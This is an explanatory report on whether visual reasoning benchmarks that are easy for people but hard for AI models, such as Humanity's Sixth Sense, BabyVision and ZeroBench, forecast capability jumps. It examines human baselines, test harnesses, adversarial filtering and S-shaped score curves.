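# Whether visual reasoning tests that are easy for people but hard for AI models predict near-term jumps in capability

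## The question, and how benchmark scores are read

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI researchers use benchmarks to compare models with one another and with people. Some visual benchmarks use pictures, video clips or puzzles that ordinary people find easy but the best AI models of the day mostly get wrong, even though those models do well on university-level science.

One such test appeared in October 2026. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues put 522 questions about photographs and video clips to 25 models and twenty people. The people got 93.1% right, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. The questions look simple. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), an announcement from Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, includes a photograph of law journals on a library shelf and the question of whether two more white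 books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that there was too little space.

A forecaster might draw any of three conclusions from a gap of almost 40 points: models will close it within a year or two, AI in general will improve sharply when they do, or current methods cannot learn something the test requires. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

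### Three claims about a low score

The fast-rise claim is that a low score on one of these tests now predicts a much higher score on the same test soon. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, leans toward this view. Its author's impression in May 2026 was that visual and spatial reasoning lagged behind reasoning over text but was growing rapidly from its lower base. Testing the claim requires a list of benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for models, chosen without regard to what happened to them later, and a count of how many rose fast. If most gained only a few points a year, the claim is wrong. If most rose fast, the claim is still not quite established, because low scores have more room to rise whatever the test is about. A benchmark on which models score 20% can gain 80 points, while one on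 which they score 90% can gain only ten. The benchmarks on the list should therefore be compared with others that had as much room to rise but that people did not find easy.

In this report, a jump is a gain of at least 30 percentage points in the best score on one benchmark within 12 months, with the scoring and test setup unchanged. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, the best score would have to reach at least 83.6% by October 2027, which is still almost ten points below the human score. The 30-point cut-off is a convention, but it is far larger than the statistical error, which is about four points either way for the best model on that test. The cut-off treats a rise from 5% to 35% the same as a rise from 65% to 95%, though the two may not take the same amount of progress. No jump is possible on a benchmark where the best score starts above 70%, because fewer than 30 points remain.

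The wider-capability claim is that a low visual score is a sign that models are about to improve across the board. Supporting it would require faster gains than before on unrelated tests or on a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. A jump in the visual score counts against the claim if other scores stay on their old trend, or if the jump comes from training on similar puzzles.

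*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score is evidence of a capability only given a theory of what that capability is. One example of the difficulty is *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. When GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it, the foundation called the result a step change in the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. It added that it was not claiming the model had general intelligence. Both judgements may be right, but a result on one test cannot settle whether capabilities in general have made a step change.

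The lasting-limit claim, by contrast, is that the gap exposes an ability that current methods will not deliver. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models in *BabyVision* on visual tasks drawn from children's textbooks and developmental tests. The best model scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%. They read this as a systemic limitation and suggested that progress may need new architectures or training methods as well as larger models. Guo and colleagues likewise describe a gap that longer reasoning and added tools narrow but do not close.

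A gap that stays wide over several generations of models, while those models improve on other tasks, would support the claim. A later model that closes the gap with broadly the same methods would refute it. The evidence so far is thin by this standard. Giving an existing model more time to think shows how much more that model can do, but reveals little about its successor. In Guo and colleagues' own results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 score 23.5%, 30.5% and 44.6%, which is difficult to reconcile with a hard limit on progress.

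### What a score depends on

Visual reasoning means working out something from a picture or video that a list of the objects in it would not provide. The term loosely covers tasks as different as following one line through a tangle of others, as in BabyVision, and guessing from open access panels that the people around an aircraft are its crew, as in Humanity's Sixth Sense. A model can improve at one of these tasks without improving at the other.

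The same model can also get very different scores on the same questions depending on its harness, the software that controls its memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. With ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. With a second harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, it scored 98.6% at the same reasoning setting and 99.9% at the best setting. On 388 of the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it ran in Claude Code, a harness that let it crop and enlarge the images. A jump therefore has to be a gain under an unchanged setup. Otherwise, a change of harness could make a forecast about the next generation of models look correct before any new model appeared.

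The counting of attempts matters as well. Pass@1 is the share of questions that a model solves in one attempt, often averaged over several runs. Pass@5 is the share it solves in at least one of five attempts, and pass^5 the share it solves in all five. If a model had an even chance on every question and each attempt were independent of the rest, the three figures would be:

- pass@1 = 0.5, or 50%
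- pass@5 = 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%
- pass^5 = 0.5⁵, or about 3%

A model's attempts at the same question are not independent. In the bookshelf example, a model that misjudges the gap once tends to misjudge it again. Guo and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra their questions without the pictures, three times each, and pass@1 fell to 6.6%. The model got 67 of the 522 questions (12.8%) right at least once and four (0.8%) right all three times. If every attempt had an independent 6.6% chance of success, the model would have got about 18.5% of the questions right at least once and about 0.03% right all three times.

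On easy questions, the choice of measure can determine whether a model appears to have mastered them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote elementary questions in groups of four close variants for *Humanity's First Exam*. The five best models reached 96% to 98% on pass@1, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that required consistent success across the variants and repeated runs.

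The run without pictures also helps estimate the floor, the region near zero or the guessing rate where scores can't distinguish one model from another. On a test with two answer options, the floor is around 50%. The top of the scale is uncertain too, because faulty questions or answer keys can make a perfect score impossible. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a results page for a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, describes a continually corrected version of that exam for researchers to use once frontier models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original.

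Saturation means that the best model score has reached either the human baseline (the score people got on the same tasks) or the highest score the test allows. Stagnation means that the top models score alike but well below the highest possible score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are close to the highest possible score and the benchmark no longer separates them, regardless of how people perform.

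Suppose people score 80% on a test of 500 questions. In March the five best models score between 59% and 61%. Those differences are well inside the error margin, so the test has stagnated. In December a new kind of model ends the stagnation by scoring 82% while its rivals remain below 70%. Models have now reached the human baseline, yet the test separates them better than it did in March. By the following August the five best models all score about 97%, and the test again fails to separate them, this time because there is almost nothing left to gain. AI therefore matched people on this test in December, but apart from the stagnation in March, the test remained useful for ranking models until August.

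The results on Humanity's Sixth Sense partly resemble those from March. Later in October 2026, Scale Labs listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, with an error margin of 4.2 points, and GPT-6 Astra at 53.6%, with a margin of 4.1 points. The order of those two could be chance. The third model on the list scored 46.6%, so the test still separated some of the leading models, and all of them scored far below people.

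### Whose score is the human baseline?

A human baseline is of little use unless readers know who was tested and how, and many benchmarks have no baseline. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, reviewed 101 reports that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. They found that 52 gave no human score and another 28 gave a score but not the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. Among papers on language-model benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) counted 146 with a human baseline and 305 without.

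When human scores are available, two accurate ones for the same test can differ widely. In the original ARC-AGI-1, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. *H-ARC* (2024) instead gave each puzzle in the training and evaluation sets to about ten random internet users, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one participant. Because that figure combines different people's successes, every individual could have scored much lower.

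ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, so every puzzle in the test is known to be solvable by people. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that its 407 paid participants succeeded in 62% of their attempts, on a pool that included many puzzles later dropped from the test. The puzzles are also harder to describe as "easy" than those in ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the average human solving time as about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

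ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on a panel of 458 paid participants. At least two people beat each game, so the foundation calls the test 100% solvable by humans. For the 25 public games, however, the published counts add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. ARC Prize scores models by comparing the number of actions they need on each level with the median for the people who finished it. Because this leaves out everyone who got stuck, the baseline represents a more able player than the panel's typical member. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median as the baseline and raised the cap on the score for a single level from 100% to 115%. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a point.

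Human scores can depend as much on viewing conditions as on which people are tested. Kang and colleagues showed participants 960 questions from ten benchmarks. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right. With the question first and no time limit, accuracy was 81.0%, and on one benchmark the conditions differed by 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people in the timed condition and six scored higher than people in the untimed one. Even untimed scores can understate human ability. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, while these participants reached at most 60.6%. They could not zoom in on the fixed-size images, so some of the targets may have been too small to see.

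The choice of human baseline changes the estimated date of saturation. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark and gains 2.5 points a month. It would reach human level in about five months if the baseline is 62%, the success rate of those ARC-AGI-2 attempts, but in twenty if the baseline is "100% solvable". For BabyVision, Chen and colleagues tested sixteen graduates on all 388 questions and groups of twenty children on a sample of twenty questions. In January 2026 the best model was ahead of the three-year-olds on the small sample but about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. It was 44 points behind the adults on the full test.

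The human score of 93.1% on Humanity's Sixth Sense is a better baseline than most, because the twenty annotators worked under the same free-form conditions as the models. But reviewers had already removed every question whose answer they could not agree on, which raises the human score. A randomly chosen person might well do worse, and models would match that person's score sooner.

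## How a test is built so that current models fail it

In adversarial filtering, test builders try candidate questions on current models and discard the ones the models get right. This lowers the model score, much as reviewers raise the human score by discarding disputed questions. A low model score at release then reflects both the models' ability and the builders' choice of questions, and a forecaster needs to know how much of it comes from that choice.

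### Three ways to build a hard visual test

Roberts, Taesiri and colleagues took filtering about as far as it can go with *ZeroBench*, which they released in February 2025 and described as "impossible" for the frontier models of the time. Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-to-run AI tests, describes the steps on its *ZeroBench* page. Twenty people wrote 140 candidate questions. Their instructions were to make each question as challenging as possible, require several steps of reasoning, and include a difficult visual component that the answer depends on. Feedback, trial runs, review and adversarial filtering cut the 140 to 100, and other researchers later checked those for errors.

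In one question, the solver sees a shop's shelves and must work out how much a customer would save with a loyalty card by buying every bottle of one brand from the top three shelves. This requires finding the right shelves, picking out the brand, counting the bottles, reading two prices and doing the arithmetic. The answer must match $11.90 exactly, so a model that miscounts by one bottle gets no credit. At release, all 20 models tested scored 0% on pass@1.

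ZeroBench's question writers were told to make the questions difficult, but not to keep them easy for ordinary people. *WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar et al., 2026) criticises ZeroBench for chaining unrelated small tasks together, such as counting chairs, counting letters and multiplying the two. A person may find each step easy but the whole question tedious and easy to get wrong. This makes ZeroBench a less clear example than BabyVision of a test that is easy for people but hard for models.

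Yin and colleagues filtered less strictly for their own test, WorldBench. They collected 2,000 images, ranging from crabs to shopping-cart pages, and wrote a question with four answer options for each. The writer tried each draft question on three or four frontier models and revised it until at least one model got it wrong. Because one wrong model is enough, four filter models could still average 75% on the questions they were tested on. In the final evaluation, the four models from the last round of question-writing scored between 48.7% and 64.0% on the whole benchmark.

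Chen and colleagues based BabyVision on what children can do. They used textbooks and developmental tests to define 22 kinds of task, and chose four or five sample images for each. They then searched for similar images and found about 4,000 candidates. Annotators removed images that depended on reading or cultural knowledge, and wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each one they kept. Two experts independently checked each question, and the final test contains the 388 on which both agreed. None of these steps required a model to fail the question.

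BabyVision's best score at release, just under 50%, is easier to interpret than ZeroBench's zero. The BabyVision score estimates how often the top-scoring model succeeds at tasks of this kind. The zero comes from questions that ZeroBench kept partly because models had already failed them.

### Why scores can rise when no model has improved

A filter that removes every question a model gets right will keep some questions that the model missed only by bad luck. Suppose a team writes 1,000 candidate questions and tests them on five equally able models. Each model has a 30% chance of solving each of 300 questions and a 2% chance of solving each of the other 700. The models each try every question once, independently, and the team keeps only the questions that all five get wrong. Each of the 300 easier questions has about a 17% chance of being kept (0.7⁵), and each of the 700 harder ones has about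 a 90% chance (0.98⁵).

| Chance that a model solves the question | Candidates | Kept | Expected correct answers from a sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 50 | 15 |
| 2% | 700 | 633 | 13 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 683 | 28 (4.1%) |

The five models have a recorded score of zero on the 683 questions. A sixth model of the same ability would average about 4%, and so would the original five if they took the test again. A chart of scores over time would then show a rise from 0% to 4% even though the models had not improved. Leaderboards exaggerate the rise because readers look at the top score. On a test of 100 of these questions, the best of five new runs would typically reach about 6%.

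The filter does make the test harder, since the same models would have averaged 10.4% on the original 1,000 questions. The drop from 10.4% to 4.1% reflects harder questions, and only the remaining 4.1 points are an artifact of the filtering. A larger panel reduces this artifact. With ten models instead of five, only about eight of the questions that each model has a 30% chance of answering correctly would remain, and a new model of equal ability would average 2.4%.

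The share of candidates that survive also limits how large the illusion can be. If *n* equally able models each make one independent attempt, and a share *r* of the questions survives, a newcomer of the same ability can expect to score at most:

1 − r^(1/n)

ZeroBench kept 100 of 140 candidate questions. If five models had done the filtering and accounted for every question removed, selection could explain a gain of at most about 6.5 percentage points. That limit would be higher if writers had already abandoned easier drafts before submission. Still, a gain of 30 points on a test like this would be far too large to attribute to selection.

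A harsher filter leaves more room for a new model's score to rise. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), logged more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that several frontier models could not answer, and sent about 13,000 questions to human reviewers. With five models in the filter, the formula would allow a new model to score up to 29%. On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers attributed these non-zero scores to noise in the models' answers. They chose not to filter again, and warned that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress.

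The real effect falls so far below the limit partly because models tend to fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Meta models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a simple formula for shared failure. Suppose a share π of questions defeats every model for a common reason, and each model independently misses any other question with probability α. The share that all *m* models miss is then:

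β(m) = π + (1 − π)αᵐ

As the panel grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the first, π. A new model might get the questions in the second term right by luck, but it will fail those in the first if it shares the earlier models' weakness. When Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models of widely varying strength, all the models missed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted only 2.3%.

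In the worked example, suppose that all models of this ability succeed or fail together on half of the questions, but independently on the other half. The filter would keep about 790 questions, and a sixth model would average 1.8% instead of 4.1%. If the models succeeded or failed together on every question, the sixth would score zero, like the first five.

The answer format also matters. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the number of questions that no model solved from zero to ten. In a four-option test such as WorldBench, a model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of solving a question it missed before. ZeroBench requires an exact answer, so lucky guesses succeed less often and the illusory rise is smaller.

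### What a score of zero can hide

A model that has probability *p* of solving each question will get all 100 wrong with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. By the usual 95% convention, a score of 0 out of 100 is therefore compatible with any true success rate up to about 3%. Similarly, in Chen's study, at least one model solved each of the 130 science questions, and the upper limit on the true rate of questions that all the models fail was also about 3%.

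This range is wide in relative terms. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of scoring zero, and a model with ten times that rate, 1%, still has a 37% chance. If both score zero, the test can't show which is better.

All 20 models answered the same 100 questions and their errors are correlated, so their results can't be pooled as 2,000 independent wrong answers, which would put the upper limit at about 0.15%. The 3% limit also doesn't apply to any model whose wrong answers were used to pick the questions, because the selection guaranteed its score of zero. Measuring how well such a model does requires a fresh run.

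Two older models scored above zero when Inspect Evals reran ZeroBench in May 2025. The December 2024 version of o1, which is older than the benchmark, got one question right with a single attempt at each. GPT-4o got none right with a single attempt at each, but one with five.

A new model must answer at least six of 100 questions correctly before we can conclude, at the conventional 95% level, that it is better than a model that scored zero. This assumes that both models took the test afresh after it was finished. If the two were equally good, each question that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. The same model would solve all of five such questions one time in 16 (about 6%), and all of six one time in 32 (about 3%).

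### What the subquestions recover

ZeroBench addresses this loss of information by including 334 easier subquestions. Each covers part of a main question, a step in the reasoning, or another quantity needed for the answer. For the shop shelves, one subquestion asks only for the normal price of a single bottle, which is $1.59.

In the May 2025 runs, GPT-4o mini scored 0% on the main questions but 16.5% on the subquestions in one attempt. It solved 26.3% of the subquestions at least once in five attempts, and 9.3% all five times. The model could therefore read some of the pictures, but far from consistently, and neither fact was visible from its main score.

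If a main question had three independent steps and a model got each right 16.5% of the time, it would solve the whole question about 0.4% of the time, and its most likely score on 100 such questions would be zero. Doubling its success rate on each step would raise the share of main questions it solves to only about 3.6%. This is one way that steady progress can go unnoticed before a sudden rise in the main score.

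A model could learn to answer the subquestions and still fail to combine them, because a subquestion specifies what to look for, while on the main question the model has to work that out itself. Subquestion scores also depend on the weighting, with GPT-4o mini scoring 16.5% when every subquestion counts equally and 24.5% when the subquestions are first averaged within each main question. Even so, when a test is near its floor, a steady rise in the subquestion score gives a forecaster better early evidence than one or two extra points on the main questions.

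### Does a filtered test measure only the quirks of its filter models?

Critics of adversarial filtering object that it may select questions that only a few models get wrong, rather than questions that are hard in general. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this on four collections of text questions, using 18 language models in turn as the filter. On one collection, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after the researchers filtered it with the strongest model. Filtering made the questions harder for nearly every model, so it had not just selected questions that the strongest model happened to get wrong.

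But filtering hurt the filter model most. When the filter and the tested model came from the same base model, the tested model almost always fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. Phang and colleagues also looked at a dataset that people had written specifically to fool certain models. The model RoBERTa-large scored well below chance on two rounds written to fool it. A model that simply lacked the ability would score about at chance, so the writers must have found examples that trigger some of RoBERTa-large's particular mistakes.

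These were small models by current standards. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured the penalty on newer models by simulating panels that keep a question only if fewer than half of the members solve it. On a set of programming tasks, being on the panel lowered a model's score by about 4.1 points with a panel of eight and 0.4 points with a panel of 96. When Li scored the panel members on answers to differently worded prompts, which the filter had not used, about a third of the penalty remained. Most of the penalty therefore came from the particular answers used in the filtering, and a smaller part from lasting weaknesses of the model.

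Penalties of this size are small compared with the gap of more than 40 points between models and adults on BabyVision. ZeroBench's filter was stricter than the majority rule Li studied, so its penalties may have been larger. WorldBench used a milder rule, and the best of the 15 models evaluated on it was one of the models used to filter questions.

Studies differ on how much filtering changes the ranking of models. Phang and colleagues found that the ranking changed a great deal with the choice of filter. *MMGist* (2026), a visual benchmark, cut 23,250 questions to 7,262 by removing those that were too easy or barely needed the picture. Average scores fell by 20 points, but the ranking of 27 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Li's results may explain the difference. On questions that survived a model filter and a later review, most of the changes in ranking were among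 models scoring near the guessing rate. Among models that scored at least 30%, only seven of 595 pairs changed places, no more than in random selections of questions. A filtered test is therefore least reliable for ranking models when it is new and all of them score near the guessing rate.

Faulty questions are a more serious problem, because they pass the filter more easily than sound ones. Suppose 2% of candidate questions have wrong answer keys and all of these pass the filter, while only 19% of candidates overall pass. Faulty questions would then make up about 11% of the test. Phang and colleagues saw a related pattern, in which stronger filters kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed. If nobody removes the faulty questions, they limit future scores in a way that looks like a lasting limit of the models.

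Test designers reply that people check the questions and that later models provide a separate test. ZeroBench was reviewed before release and checked further afterwards. For WorldBench, outside volunteers audited 100 randomly chosen questions, and the team used the problems they found to guide a review of all the others with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Such checks can find wrong answers and ambiguous wording, but they cannot show whether a sound question is hard for models in general or only for the models used to filter the questions.

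Later models had no part in the filtering, so their scores can test the objection that ZeroBench captures little more than the slips of a few models from early 2025. If that were true, newer models should soon have solved most of it. The best of 26 newer systems tested over the following year still solved only a minority of the questions, which is good evidence against the strong form of the objection. Models from different developers may still share the same quirks, as the studies of correlated errors would suggest. This matters less for a forecast than it seems, because a quirk that new models keep inheriting will hold scores down just as a missing ability would. BabyVision is also evidence that a test can produce low scores without filtering, since its questions were not selected this way and the best model failed half of them.

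## How steady progress can produce a sudden rise in score

A model can get better at the separate steps of a ZeroBench question for months before it answers a whole question correctly. Scores on most benchmarks also tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again, because they can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A forecaster should therefore expect a steep stretch even if models improve at a constant rate.

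### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on a formula for that curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point.

Nobody observes these three quantities directly, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates them by finding the values that best reproduce models' actual scores. Suppose model X scores 50% on benchmark A and 20% on benchmark B, while model Y scores 50% on B and hasn't taken A. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.21, B is 6.6 points harder than A, and Y is 6.6 points more capable than X. The formula then predicts that Y would score 80% on A. With enough overlapping results, a computer can also estimate the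 slopes from how far apart weaker and stronger models score on each benchmark.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one. It then adjusts them together to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

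Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scores show only how far apart models and benchmarks are. To fix the scale, the current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the index now estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best fit. Neither version of the method uses release dates or computing power, so a straight-line rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

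Scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, show the three regions of the curve. In an earlier fit of the index, Epoch AI lists these results:

| Model | Index | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 1% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.1 | 6% |
| o3-mini | 140.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 149.6 | 91% |

When the score was near its floor, a gain of about three index points raised it by five percentage points. The next eleven index points raised it by 71 percentage points, and the nine after that by only 14.

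### How fast the index has risen

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's analysis of data from 1 September 2026. The top score among non-reasoning models rose by six points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Both rates are the slopes of straight lines fitted to the models that set a record on release, but the record rises in steps. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year. The largest step between record-setting reasoning models was six points, from o1-mini to o1 in December 2024.

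There is good but not conclusive evidence that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the scores of record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with scores rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Refitting the line to resampled data gave speed-ups of 1.3 to 3.1 times and bend dates from March 2023 to August 2024. Ho and colleagues had found a similar speed-up of 1.95 times, also from April 2024, but their detection method flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

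Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes of curve by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. The best overall was a pair of separate straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, with a one-time jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. A continuous line with a bend cannot jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the higher points. That may be why the bend falls five months before the first reasoning model.

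The speed-up appeared on three of the four measures in that study, all of which focus heavily on programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both fields, so it is easy to train models on them by trial and error. The fourth measure, from WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. None of the four measures concentrated on visual reasoning. The pace of fourteen points a year was measured for AI models in general, so applying it to a visual test is an assumption.

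### From index points to months

On the S-curve, a score rises from 10% to 90% over 4.39/a index points, where a is the slope. Epoch AI gives the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index, to the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, which are visual, and WeirdML, which is not. Their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, so the rise takes about 21 index points on ARC-AGI and 55 on WeirdML.

| | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
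|---|---|---|
| Index points from 10% to 90% | 21 | 55 |
| Time needed at 14 points a year | 1.5 years | 3.9 years |
| Time needed at 6 points a year | 3.5 years | 9.1 years |
| Score one year after 20%, at 14 points a year | 83% | 43% |
| Largest possible gain in 12 months, at 14 points a year | 63 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

These values come from the fitted curves, not from recorded scores. At 14 index points a year, every benchmark with a slope above about 0.09 will at some stage produce a jump, meaning a gain of at least 30 percentage points within 12 months. WeirdML's slope is too shallow to produce one at that pace. With ARC-AGI's slope, any starting score between about 2.5% and 67% leads to a jump within a year. Progress doesn't have to accelerate for this to happen. Even at the older pace of six points a year, the ARC-AGI curve rises just fast enough to produce a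 jump as it passes through the middle of the score range.

A year of progress at the same pace would raise the best score on Humanity's Sixth Sense from 53.6% to 96% with the steeper slope, or to 78% with the shallower one. Only the rise to 96% would count as a jump.

Ho and colleagues relate the steepness of a slope to how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. When all the questions are about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them in a short time, whereas they improve gradually on questions that range from trivial to very hard. Adversarial filtering removes the easier questions, which may narrow the range and make the slope steeper. Nobody seems to have measured this for the visual tests, and a filtered test can still contain questions of very different difficulty.

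On multiple-choice tests, the curve starts at the guessing rate. For the WeirdML measure in its 2026 study, Epoch AI subtracted that rate and rescaled the rest. By the same method, a score of 40% on a test with four answer options becomes (40 − 25)/75, or 20%. Someone who reads the raw 40% as nearly halfway up the curve will expect the steep part to end sooner than it does.

### How little a zero reveals about timing

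Models that score zero can be very different distances from the steep part of the curve. Two models with true success rates of 0.5% and 0.005% would both probably score zero on 100 questions. If the curve has ARC-AGI's slope and models gain 14 index points a year, new models would reach 50% about 22 months after the first model and 40 months after the second.

A model that scores zero on 100 questions could have a true success rate of up to 3%. At the same slope and pace, a model at 3% would take 14 months to reach 50%. A zero therefore gives a rough earliest date for reaching 50%, but no latest date. Even the earliest date depends on the slope, which nobody can estimate while every model scores zero.

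Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Dates predicted from these estimates would tend to be too late. In the current index, Epoch AI enters a zero as 0.1%, because its statistical model cannot handle an exact zero. This convention is reasonable, but it gives the same score to a model that is close to its first correct answer and one that is years away.

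The exact shape of the curve near zero is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well. With the straight line, a model below a certain capability has a true success rate of exactly zero, rather than a small one that rises slowly. The figures of 22 and 40 months hold only if the S-curve is right near zero, where there are hardly any data to test it.

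### When every step has to be right

The S-curve describes how scores change but doesn't explain why. One possible reason for a steep rise is that errors compound across steps, as in ZeroBench's multi-step questions. If a model must get all *n* steps right, and gets each right independently with probability *p*, it solves the question with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success on each step | Three-step question | Ten-step question |
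|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

Raising success on each step from 50% to 80% adds only 11 percentage points to the score on ten-step questions, but raising it from 80% to 95% lifts the score from 11% to 60%. If success on a single step follows a curve with ARC-AGI's slope, models improving at the current pace would go from 80% to 95% per step in a little over six months.

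Compounding makes the score rise later but faster. Under the same assumptions, the ten-step score reaches 50% about 11 months after the single-step score does. It climbs from 10% to 90% in 13 months, compared with 18 months for the single-step score.

In practice, models can correct their mistakes, so one wrong step need not spoil the answer. Questions also differ in difficulty, and the more a test mixes easy and hard questions, the less suddenly its score will rise. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on half the questions and 61% on the other half. Its average is still 80% per step, but it solves about 46% of the ten-step questions, instead of the 11% it would solve if it got 80% of steps right on every question. It solves most of the easier half and almost none of the harder half, so the overall score will rise in two stages as models improve.

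The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts. Pass^5 compounds like a five-step question, while pass@5 rises much earlier:

- With a 20% chance on each attempt, pass@5 is 67% and pass^5 is 0.03%.
- With an 80% chance, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%.

With ARC-AGI's slope and 14 points a year, as before, pass@5 would reach 50% about 16 months before pass^5 if every question were equally hard and attempts were independent. Two people plotting the same models on the same questions, one using pass@5 and the other pass^5, could then disagree by more than a year about when the breakthrough came.

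Pass@5 and pass^5 are closer together in practice than they would be if attempts were independent and every question equally hard. Under those assumptions, GPT-4o mini's 16.5% on the ZeroBench subquestions would give a pass@5 of 59% and a pass^5 of 0.01%, but the actual figures were 26.3% and 9.3%. Pass@5 is still a useful early signal when pass@1 is near zero, but it gives less warning than those assumptions suggest.

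### Is the suddenness only in the scoring?

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether such rises are real. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most of them result from the choice of metric. On arithmetic problems, the share of fully correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family rose sharply with model size, while a measure of how far each answer was from the right one improved smoothly. Testing on more problems also showed that small models that had appeared to score zero got a few answers right. Both results are expected if errors compound, since a multi-digit answer is wrong if any digit is wrong.

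Du and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a smoother metric does not remove every threshold. They compared models by how well they had learned to predict text during training. On some tasks, performance stayed at the guessing level until that measure passed a certain point, even with metrics that give partial credit. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of a 2025 paper by Schaeffer and a larger group, how well training compute predicts a benchmark score depends on the metric.

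Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a real change. A shopper who asks how much a loyalty card would save needs the exact amount, so an answer with nine correct steps out of ten is useless. For that shopper, a rise in score from 11% to 60% is a real and sudden change. But it is not evidence that models suddenly improved at reading prices or counting bottles, which the wider-capability claim would need.

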